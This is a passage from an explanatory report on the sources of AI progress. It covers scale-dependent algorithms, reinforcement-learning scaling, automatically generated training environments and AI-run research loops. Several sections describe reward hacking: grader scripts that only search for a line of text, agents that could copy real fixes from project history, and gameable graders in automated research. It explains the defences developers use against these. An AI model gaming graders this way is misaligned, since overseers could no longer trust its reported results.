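| Encoding of word order | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function inside each block | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | Cosine instead of older schedules | Under 1.05× |

Even these modest figures overstate the total, because testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributes. Four reversions together should have multiplied the compute needed by 3.55, but a network with all four needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it.

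Together, the changes multiplied efficiency by 7.9 at small scale, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better tokenisers brings the total to about 76, which is nearly 300 times too small to explain the estimated overall gain.

The rest of the explanation is the growth of the transformer's advantage with compute, mentioned earlier. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes and fitted the curve

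error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster. Setting the two errors equal gives a compute multiplier that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, which means that it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth a factor of 352.

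The other improvement that grew with scale was a change in how developers spend compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the network and the amount of text should grow together. The two approaches perform about equally in the range that Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger scales, and by 2023 switching to DeepMind's approach had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much compute. All the improvements that do not depend on scale contribute a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplying this by the gains from the two scale-dependent changes gives a total of about 3,360. Those two changes account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings.

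That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could be better data, many small inventions, or error in the extrapolation. Error is a serious possibility because the experiments took eight graphics chips three days, on models of at most 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured values at 10¹⁶ operations. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction would remain the largest contributors across that range. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a few scale-dependent changes mattered most than for any particular total.

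Gundlach and colleagues' estimate may even understate the role of scale. They assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant advantage of a factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this advantage also grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. Forethought also cites work suggesting that the benefit of data filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If both findings hold at the frontier, the lead that data had in Patel and Han's experiment would narrow or disappear there.

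Scale dependence also makes annual rates of progress hard to interpret. In a series of modern transformers that differ only in being trained with more compute each year, efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to a standard transformer. Some of the past decade's "algorithmic progress" came from the transformer, invented in 2017, because its advantage over the LSTM grew as training compute increased.

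For the research account, this matters most in the choice of experiments, because an AI system that does research will want to save compute by testing many ideas on small models. A small experiment in 2020 would have shown no advantage for the Chinchilla recipe, and some valuable methods might look worse than the old ones until they are tested at a large enough scale. The opposite error is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing each idea at several sizes and comparing the slopes helps, but it takes more compute, and the answer can remain uncertain, as Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation shows.

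Forethought adds that a method whose advantage grows with scale becomes easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer, somebody soon would, because even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM on today's hardware. Researchers with more compute for experiments may therefore need less insight.

### What the pretraining studies leave out

All these studies mainly cover pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cover progress only up to 2023, and Patel and Han acknowledge that many of the gains of the past two years came from RL. No comparable experiment exists for RL, partly because RL is the last of many training stages and its results depend on all the earlier ones.

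OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, learned through RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Epoch AI roughly estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to achieve this kind of improvement, based on the known relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores. It would have needed about ten times as much to match the gains of early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

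Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. Progress had sped up on three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests). One straight line for non-reasoning models and a second for reasoning models described these measures best. The second line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML's tasks allow a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and RL training has not concentrated on those conditions. The pattern suggests that progress sped up on the kinds of task developers trained models to do, though WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

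Within the same few months, developers increased RL, models began to write long chains of thought, and users began to pay for much more computation per answer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* tries to separate the effects of training and use. OpenAI's published charts imply that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation per answer, or about 10,000 times as much RL. When Anthropic turned one of its models into a reasoning model, RL raised the score a little at a fixed answer length, but most of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long. The model could make good use of that length only because of RL, so this gain also can't be divided uniquely between RL and longer answers.

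RL also depends on pretraining, because a model that fails every attempt learns nothing. Forethought notes that small models gain much less from RL and reach a plateau sooner. GPT-2 would have learned almost nothing from the same environments. The gains of 2025 therefore came partly from the pretraining that made the first successes in RL possible.

### A rise that can happen only once

RL was cheap at first because little of it was needed. On Ord's illustrative figures, o1's RL added about 1% to the cost of pretraining. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3, which would raise the total from 1.01 times the cost of pretraining to 1.1 times. By July 2025 xAI reported using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining in Grok 4. Another tenfold increase in RL would raise the total from 2 times the cost of pretraining to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord estimates that RL compute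 had grown about a million-fold by November 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. A second million-fold increase would cost a million times as much as the first.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* used this to forecast a slowdown. If a rapid rise in RL's share of compute had shortened the doubling time from seven months to three and a half, the old pace should return once RL took up a large share of spending, probably in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace produce almost seven doublings instead of three and a half, which makes time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That gain, equal to two extra years of progress at the old pace, would remain after the slowdown.

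The forecast assumes that progress depended on the amount of RL compute. Not every developer had run out of room to increase it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. Environments were also getting better, and there is no obvious reason for that to stop once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. Redwood Research argued against predictions of a sudden leap from better environments. It said that a steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it, and that companies move their effort to the next advance when one is exhausted. This argument works equally well against predictions of a slump when gains from RL run out.

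### What has happened since

The predicted slowdown has not clearly arrived. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% time horizon doubled about every two and a half months. At an 80% success rate, however, Opus 4.6 was on a slower trend that began with o3, which is consistent with a one-time jump. METR's later horizon estimates are too unreliable to distinguish sustained faster growth from a one-time jump, though Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

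The ECI is a cruder check, but it does not depend on long tasks. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released about 14 months earlier, in June 2024. The leading score then rose another 16 points in the 13 months to September 2026. That is slightly slower but well above half the earlier pace, though the points may not all be equal in size. Progress at Anthropic sped up to about twice its earlier rate, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

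Something must have replaced the easy gains from RL, and compute, data and algorithms are again all candidates. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, may be an example of gains from compute. It showed about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, since the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. Such an increase is hard to repeat every few months.

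But larger training runs can't explain all the gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ord estimates that the pretraining behind o3 took around 10²⁵. At the fivefold annual growth given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute would rise from that level past 10²⁶ in less than a year and a half. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore seem to have improved without their training compute keeping up with its historical growth, although Mythos may be an exception. Epoch AI had already observed that capabilities rose during 2025 with little growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely reason than methods whose advantage grows with scale.

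Models have also learned to benefit from more computation after training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computation per task used in their training from newer ones that keep improving well beyond it. He expects better management of long contexts and teams of agents to raise the limit further. If he is right, a model could keep gaining from working longer even after RL became too expensive to scale up. Those gains would come from both the environments that taught it to work that way and the software that lets it continue.

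## How training environments are generated automatically

The environment account depends on models being able to turn data into training environments cheaply. Developers do this in several ways, which differ mainly in where the grader comes from. It can come from tests that programmers wrote for their own use, from a model that writes a whole simulated application, from a program that computes the answer while generating the problem, or from an existing environment, where a model keeps the grader and redesigns the other parts.

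### Converting code repositories

Public code is the easiest data to convert into training environments, because programmers record their work as a series of changes, often with tests. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, which may link to a report of the bug it fixes. The report can serve as the instructions, the code before the change as the starting state, and the tests as the grader.

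*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates training environments from GitHub pull requests made between 2021 and 2025. A language model first separates each change into the fix and the new tests. An agent then installs the project's dependencies and writes a script that should fail on the buggy version and succeed on the fixed one. The agent can switch between the two versions to test the script, and it keeps revising until the script works or it runs out of turns. These retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set.

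An agent can also write such a script without having it run the code. For example, a script that searches the source file for a line added by the fix will fail on the old version and succeed on the new one. But if used as a grader, it would reject a correct fix written differently and accept a broken one that contains the line. SWE-Universe therefore has a model inspect each script during building and send back any that don't run the code. When Claude Opus 4.5 built environments for 320 sample pull requests, 85.0% of its scripts distinguished the two versions, but only 77.8% did so by running the code. The gap was smaller, 82.5% against 78.4%, for a builder model that Chen and colleagues had trained only on examples where the script succeeded by running the code.

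| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 33.3 million |
| Left after filtering, mainly for size, tests and a linked bug report | About 1 million |
| Working environments built from these | 717,122 |
| Further environments from pull requests with no linked report | 90,571 |
| Total | 807,693 |

About 2.4% of the pull requests became environments. The filters removed most of the others, since about three quarters of the builds succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe the computing resources they used but give no dollar cost. Each build ran on its own rented cloud server, and the builder model used only about 3 billion of its 80 billion weights for each token.

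A larger model then attempted the tasks, and a smaller one was trained on 500,000 of its successful attempts. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, rose from 50.3% to over 61%. In a separate experiment, RL in the environments raised another model's score from about 32% to 42% on a version of the test that covers several programming languages.

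Many pull requests come without tests. Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026), in *OriGent*, worked with repositories for designing computer hardware, where more than half of the usable pull requests did not touch a test file. Their agents wrote the tests. Tests of the intended change had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and tests of related functions had to pass on both. A second agent checked each task description against the tests and revised 51.7% of the descriptions because they left out something the tests required or gave away the solution. Of 257,099 pull requests, 25,003 passed the filters and 18,257 became working tasks.

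Training on these tasks raised a small open model's score from 40.8% to 74.2% on a benchmark of hardware bugs from other repositories. Imitating solutions from a stronger model, which scored 92.6% on the same benchmark, accounted for 26.0 points of the gain, and RL accounted for the other 7.4. A lab training the world's best model has no stronger model to imitate, so results like this one probably overstate how much the same environments would improve a frontier model.

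Other pipelines start from less material or set larger tasks for the model. *CodeMidas* (2026) uses only source code, without bug reports or pull requests, and bases its tests on what the original program does when run. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) has the model rebuild a complete project from a written specification, and provides 10,159 such environments with a median size of 4,200 lines of code. Laboratories use similar methods in their own training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, built from real bug reports.

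Documents and work records can also be turned into training environments when they contain something to check a model's answers against. A model can write a question about a passage, and the passage then supplies the correct answer. A company's record of a refund shows the accounts before and after a clerk processed it, so a program can compare a model's result with the clerk's.

### Writing an application from scratch

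Shops, airlines and banks do not publish their internal systems and would not accept thousands of practice orders from an AI agent in training. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write substitute applications. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, starts with the names of 100 popular websites, which GPT-5 uses to invent 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel-booking service.

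GPT-5 begins each scenario by writing ten tasks that a user might want done. It then designs a database that supports those tasks and fills it with the sample records they require. Next, it designs the tools an agent can use, such as one for searching products and one for placing orders, and writes the code behind them. Finally, it writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt. If the task were to change the delivery address on an order, the check would look for the new address in that order's record.

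The pipeline runs each piece of code as soon as GPT-5 has written it. If the code crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times, though it needed about 1.1 attempts on average. A typical environment has 18 database tables, 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

During training, a judging model grades each attempt using the result of the database check and the record of the agent's actions. A completed task receives a reward of 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0. A badly formed tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the environments. Training ran for up to 96 updates, each using 64 tasks with 16 attempts per task. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that had not been used to make the environments.

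| Benchmark | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3: choosing and calling functions | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench: customer-service conversations | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe: real online tools | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, but the largest gains came on easy tasks. The middle-sized model improved by 26.7 points on the BFCLv3 tasks that need the fewest function calls and by 1.1 points on those that need the most. Training on only 10 environments made the smallest model much worse, while training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it more.

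Wang and colleagues compared their environments with two alternatives. In one, GPT-5 made up the response to every tool call, with no database behind it. The middle-sized model trained this way scored 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly below its score before training. Training on the other, a set of 191 environments written as code called EnvScaler, produced a better score on τ²-bench, 39.4, but the BFCLv3 score fell to 36.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tasks EnvScaler started from overlap with τ²-bench.

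The gains also depended on how much of the interaction history the model saw during training. Deployed agents often see only the most recent part of a long interaction, so Wang and colleagues cut the history in the same way during training. When they instead trained and tested the smallest model on full histories, with the same environments, it scored 55.4 on BFCLv3. The environments therefore raised its score by almost ten points with shortened histories but only half a point with full ones. The same kind of dependence between data and training method makes it hard to separate the contributions of data and algorithms to past progress.

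### Programs that compute their own answers

A simulated shop still needs a judge to decide whether the agent did what the customer wanted, but for many reasoning problems, a program can generate the question and the correct answer together. This is another case of the solve-verify asymmetry, except that the program can often compute the answer as well as check it.

Suppose a program invents six towns, A to F, and joins some of them at random with roads of these lengths:

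A–B 4, A–C 2, B–C 1, B–D 5, C–D 8, C–E 10, D–E 2, D–F 6, E–F 3

The model is given this list and has to answer with the length of the shortest route from A to F. The program computes the correct answer with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from A to each town, nearest first: 2 for C, 3 for B, 8 for D, 10 for E and 13 for F. The shortest route to F, A–C–B–D–E–F, passes through every town. The routes that look most direct, A–B–D–F and A–C–E–F, both have a length of 15. The grader gives 1 for the answer 13 and 0 for anything else.

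With 60 towns, the program needs no changes and still finishes in a fraction of a second, while the model has to keep track of hundreds of running totals in text. The developer gets an endless supply of new problems, a simple way to make them harder, and answers that no person has to label. However, the program has this advantage only while the model has to answer in text. A model that can run code could write Dijkstra's algorithm itself, so these environments may train careful reasoning, but they do not challenge an agent with a computer.

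Other problems are hard to solve, even with a program, but easy to check. A generating program might choose 8 and 13, mix them with 3, 4 and 10, and ask for numbers from the list that add up to 21. Checking an answer only requires adding its numbers, while finding one takes much longer as the list grows. The grader must check the sum rather than look for 8 and 13, because 3, 8 and 10 also add up to 21.

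Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, trained models to write such programs for themselves. In their method, EvoEnv, a single model alternates between writing environments in the Python programming language and solving problems from them. It starts from ten examples, which include sorting numbers, packing a knapsack and finding the critical links in a network. A new environment has to pass these tests before the model can train on it:

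| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Structure | The code is valid Python and contains the required functions |
| Execution | It runs with several random seeds and difficulty settings |
| Repeatability | The same seed always gives the same problem and answer |
| Variety | Different seeds and settings give different problems and answers |
| Grading | The stored answer earns reward; altered and malformed answers do not |
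| Review | The model reads the code three times and finds no error in any reading |
| Difficulty | The model solves at least one of eight sample problems, but not all |
| Novelty | The text and code are not too similar to those of earlier environments |

The model also earns reward for the environments it writes. Apart from a bonus for novelty, the reward for an environment that passes the first five tests is

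exp(−(a − 0.3)² ÷ 2σ²)

where a is the share of sample problems that the model solves and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from its peak. The reward is highest when the model solves 30%. Shi and colleagues chose a target below half because the model keeps improving, and an environment that it already solves half the time soon becomes too easy.

They trained three models for 100 steps each and tested them on eight mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. The table shows the average scores.

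| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Fixed set of 17,000 mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Fixed environments written by people | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| Single problems written by a model (R-Zero) | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. It raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already good at reasoning, from 72.4 to 74.8, while both kinds of fixed material lowered it. That gain is modest, and some of the individual gains come from one run of a small test. The model's improvement on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was about 10 questions out of 198. The fixed mathematics problems also differ in subject from EvoEnv's, so comparing against them is a poor test of whether adaptation helps. The environments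 written by people are a fairer comparison, and EvoEnv beat them by 5.6 points on this model.

The training records of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fit Shi and colleagues' explanation that EvoEnv kept its problems difficult enough. The model's average score on the training problems fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the environments became harder, while its accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. When the model trained on a fixed set of environments, that accuracy stayed near 72%.

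### Why difficulty has to follow the model

RL that compares attempts at the same task learns nothing when they all pass or all fail. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% |

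When a model succeeds at a task 50% of the time, nearly every group of eight attempts is useful because it includes both successes and failures. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight usually contains only failures, and the model learns nothing from it. Making 64 attempts would raise the chance of a mixed result to 73%, but would take eight times as much compute. Once a model has improved from 50% to 98% on a task, it gains as little from more attempts as a model that succeeds 2% of the time.

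Many tasks in large generated sets are too easy or too hard. Cui and colleagues tested 8,199 tasks before using them for RL and kept 2,163, about a quarter. They kept a task if a small model solved it once or twice in up to four attempts, or if that model always failed but a stronger one succeeded. In Agent World Model, each model failed 24% to 28% of the training tasks on every attempt throughout its training.

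Measuring difficulty from a few attempts is unreliable. A model that solves a set of problems 2% of the time still has a 15% chance of at least one success in EvoEnv's eight trials. Each trial is a single attempt at a different problem, so EvoEnv can't distinguish an environment of moderately hard problems from one in which half are trivial and half are impossible. Both would show a success rate near 50%, but the second would teach the model nothing, because repeated attempts at any one problem would all have the same result.

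### Redesigning environments around failures

A single success rate also doesn't show why the model fails. Engineers normally read through failed attempts, guess what the model finds hard and adjust the next round of training. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this job to Qwen3-4B, the model being trained. The model was learning to guide several agents across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. After each round, it received a count of its mistakes on each grid size and chose the settings for the next 4,000 practice problems. It could change how many problems used each grid size, how many holes they contained and how often one agent had to wait for another.

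All the training problems had two agents. On tests with three agents, the untrained model produced valid routes 14.8% of the time. Training on one fixed, randomly chosen group of settings raised this rate to 40.4%, and letting the model revise the settings during training raised it to 51.7%. When the untrained model chose the settings instead, the rate was 45.2%, so training on the task seems to have made the model better at choosing its own training settings.

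The result also depends on what the model reads before choosing. When Chen and colleagues added a full description of the RL algorithm and reward to the prompt, the result fell to 38.8%, below that of the fixed settings. With the best version of the prompt, the model left the shares of most grid sizes unchanged and reduced the share of the largest grids, which were still too hard to learn much from. Chen and colleagues chose this version from six by comparing their scores on the evaluation problems, which probably inflates the final result. A carefully chosen fixed mixture might also have done better than a random one.

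*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) modifies an existing environment but leaves its grader unchanged. Suppose an agent in a simulated house has to put a clean mug on a desk. If the agent searches poorly, a layer of software around the environment can hide the mug in a drawer before the attempt begins. It can also shorten the description of the room, forbid certain actions or add a second task after the first. A model reads the agent's past attempts, identifies a weakness, writes a change that targets it and tests the change on new attempts. The model keeps the change only if the task is still possible and has become more useful for practice.

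In most of their tests, Huang and colleagues extracted written advice from the agent's attempts and added it to the agent's instructions, without retraining the agent. On unfamiliar household tasks, the agent succeeded 70.4% of the time with advice from the changed environments, compared with 61.4% with advice from the originals. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate improved from 49.9% to 52.6%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. When they used RL, success rose from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar household tasks but slipped from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar ones.

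Watching a model attempt each new version is slow when one attempt involves building a whole program. *From Repositories to Training Environments* replaces these attempts with a score calculated from the code:

score = validity × coupling × scope

Validity is 1 if the original program passes the tests and an empty project fails them, and 0 otherwise. Coupling is the share of function pairs in which one function calls the other, directly or through other functions. Scope rises with the logarithms of the program's length and of the number of outside packages it uses. An agent revises the program, its description and its tests for up to 12 rounds, and keeps a change only if it raises the measure the agent was trying to improve.

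A model trained on the resulting environments improved from 23.8% to 46.4% on a test of building complete projects, compared with 41.3% without the revisions. Averaged over five coding benchmarks, the gain was 6.4 points without the revisions, and the revisions added another 2.1. Tasks tended to be harder in environments with larger scope. The teacher model's success rate fell from 23.0% in the fifth of environments with the smallest scope to 13.4% in the fifth with the largest. But a score based on code cannot adapt to the model being trained.

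### What an environment costs

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the 2025 Redwood Research post, set his $1 billion budget for environments at about a twentieth of a leading laboratory's yearly spending, which he estimated at around $30 billion for OpenAI. The lower of his two prices, $100 per environment, covers about an hour of a software engineer's time. He estimated that training on one hard task costs $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 long attempts at 10 cents to $1 each.

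Generated environments can cost far less than $100. Wang and colleagues report that the stages of Agent World Model cost $57.09 per 100 samples. That is 57 cents for an application with ten tasks, or about 77 cents if the figure for writing graders covers only one task per application. At the higher figure, 1,000 applications cost less than $800. A budget of $1 billion would allow about $1,240 for each of SWE-Universe's 807,693 environments, which is probably far more than it costs to run a small model and a rented server for one build.

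At these prices, making an environment is no longer the main expense. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the one-time cost of making a task runnable from the recurring cost of running it at every attempt. In Agent World Model, the judging model alone cost about $1.80 per update, or 5 cents per task over all of training, nearly as much as making the task. To select tasks, Cui and colleagues needed up to 15 trial attempts for each one they kept, which would add $1.50 to $15 at Greenblatt's prices.

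A bad environment that costs only a few cents to make can waste hundreds of dollars of training compute. It therefore makes sense for a laboratory to spend much of the money it saves by generating environments automatically on checking and selecting them.

Greenblatt doubted that AI systems would soon build high-quality environments mostly on their own. He guessed that engineers took a few days to build a new class of environment, and that a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time to do the same. He expected models to reach that level in about three years. The pipelines described here are consistent with his view, since in each one researchers designed the class of environment and the checks, and models produced the individual examples.

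### Wrong graders and reward hacking

Two judging models examined 100 of Agent World Model's environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most of the bugs were minor, such as a failure to handle an empty input, but some made tasks impossible to complete. These bugs blocked 14.0% or 11.5% of the tasks, depending on the judge. The same judges found that bugs blocked about half of the tasks in EnvScaler.

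The choice of grader can determine whether training helps. Wang and colleagues trained the smallest model three times with the same environments but different graders. The trained model's BFCLv3 score fell from 54.9 to 51.9 with a judging model that was given only the record of the attempt, rose to 55.7 with only the database check, and rose to 64.5 with both. Used alone, the database check marks a correct attempt as a failure if the simulated application has a fault, and the judging model has no information about what changed in the database. Even the combined grader is not fully consistent. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 attempts five times each, its verdicts changed 9.2% of the time, and an open model's changed 23.7% of the time.

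Repeated review helps catch errors before training starts. Shi and colleagues compared EvoEnv's reviewer, a small model, with the stronger GPT-5.4 on 79 environments that had passed all the automatic tests. GPT-5.4 found bugs in 35 of them. A single review by the small model caught 34% of these faulty environments. Rejecting any environment that failed at least one of three reviews caught 88%, but also removed five that GPT-5.4 judged correct. The small model was still poor at noticing errors that involved several functions.

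Reward hacking can occur while a model builds an environment, as with the scripts that only search for a line of text, or later, when a model practises in it. Cui and colleagues delete each project's history, because an agent could copy the real fix from it, and cut off network access while collecting solutions. In EvoEnv, the reviewer's verdict determines whether an environment is used for training but does not affect the reward for writing it, so the model has no incentive to write code that merely persuades the reviewer.

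A rule can also encourage a bad habit without any bug or deliberate trick. After training in Agent World Model, the middle-sized model's score for resisting hallucination on BFCLv3 fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the rule against badly formed tool calls also penalised refusals, even when no tool was suitable.

### Repetitive tasks

A model that earns reward for valid environments can keep rewriting the first one that works. EvoEnv discourages this with a bonus for novelty, which grows when recent environments resemble each other. Without the bonus, EvoEnv's average gain on Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 2.4 points to 0.6. Removing the rewards for validity and suitable difficulty instead reduced the gain to 0.5. The bonus did not prevent all repetition, and 68% of the environments in one run involved number theory.

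Real data can be repetitive too. After Cui and colleagues filtered pull requests for quality, 10,170 of the remaining 35,173 came from one operating-system project, Zephyr, so they set that project aside. Agent World Model limits the number of scenarios in each category and removes near-duplicates. These steps can make tasks differ from each other, but they don't ensure that the tasks resemble the work people want done. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and realism.

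### Work with no cheap check

Researchers usually leave out work that a program cannot check. Cui and colleagues drop changes that need physical hardware to test. *From Repositories to Training Environments* excludes projects that have graphical interfaces or need outside services. Shi and colleagues limit their claims to problems whose answers a short program can produce and grade, and make no claims about open-ended judgement, human preferences or long physical simulations. Huang and colleagues had no automatic generator to compare with their own method, even for office work with documents and spreadsheets.

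A judging model can grade some of this work, but the results from Agent World Model suggest that the judge needs firm evidence. A database can show whether an agent issued a refund, but not whether it should have offered one. For a legal strategy or a research plan, the evidence may arrive years later or never. Developers can still pay experts to write scoring guides for such tasks, but the cost then depends on the experts' time instead of staying at a few cents per task.

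## How AI systems improve optimisers, kernels and architectures

New training methods are often easy to test, unlike legal strategies. To find out whether a new optimiser works, a developer can train a small model with it and see whether the error falls. An AI agent can run hundreds of such tests without supervision.

### Propose, test, keep or discard

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a simple version of this process under the name autoresearch. The agent starts with a working program that trains a small language model, then repeats these steps:

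1. Read the code and the results of earlier experiments, and propose a change.
2. Edit the code.
3. Train the model for a few minutes and measure its error on text outside the training set.
4. Keep the change if the error fell. Otherwise, restore the previous code.
5. Record the result.

The error is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the text using the model's predictions. Better predictions lower this number. A few rounds might go like this, with invented figures.

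| Change | Bits per byte | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting program) | 0.950 | |
| Use twice as much text per update | 0.954 | Discard |
| Normalise two of the inputs to attention | 0.944 | Keep |
| Stop shrinking the weights slightly at each update | 0.947 | Discard |
| Widen the network | 0.939 | Keep |

The agent discards the version that scores 0.947, although it beats the starting program, because by then the score to beat is 0.944.

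Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that carried over, according to the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Together, these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2's quality from 2.02 hours to 1.80, which is like having 1.12 times the compute.

Some changes help only in combination, so a loop that keeps a single best version can miss them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs, uses language models to alter the promising ones, and drops those that score badly. Recursive, a company that automates AI research, also follows many lines of work at once. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026) describes how the company's system combines promising branches and checks each result for reward hacking and luck before counting it as progress.

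The loop has the same parts as a training environment, including a grader that the agent can cheat. It normally improves only the program under test, but a developer can also train the agent by using the scores as rewards. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) turns pretraining and post-training research into such environments and tries both evolutionary search and RL in them. The RL version fits both accounts of progress because it trains a model in an environment to do AI research.

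Without that extra step, the agent is no better at research after 700 experiments than at the start. Wen likewise argues that repeated optimisation is not by itself recursive self-improvement. In a few systems, such as AIDE², the program being tested is the research agent itself.

### Why kernels suit the loop best

The agent can time a new kernel in a fraction of a second on the chip it is meant for, using matrices as large as those in the real model. Timings vary slightly, but the agent can average thousands of runs. It can also compare the kernel's output with that of an older, slower kernel. A kernel that is faster at the real size will normally be faster in the real training run too.

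To test an optimiser or a training recipe, the agent has to train a model, and two runs of the same program end with different errors because the starting weights and the order of the text are random. If the error of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0028. Out of 100 changes that have no real effect, about 50 will then beat the old program in a single comparison, and about 14 will beat it by more than 0.003. Averaging ten runs of each program would remove almost all of those 14 false improvements, but it would take ten times as much compute.

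A small gain may also disappear in a larger model. This risk is greatest for architectures, so the agent has to test each new architecture at several model sizes. To make those tests fair, it may have to adjust the learning rate and write a new kernel for the design.

Such tests take a lot of computing time even for small models. OpenRSI, a research community building a benchmark from open model-development projects, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 Nvidia H100 chip-hours per run. Its models have between 550 million and about 2.5 billion weights, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. The same chip time would cover about 220,000 five-minute tests.

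The forum post *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement* separates original ideas, such as a new way to connect a transformer's layers, from simpler optimisation tasks by how much effort it takes to verify them. It argues that AI will contribute little to the original ideas as long as its research judgement is worse than people's and laboratories have more ideas than compute to test them.

### What a faster kernel is worth

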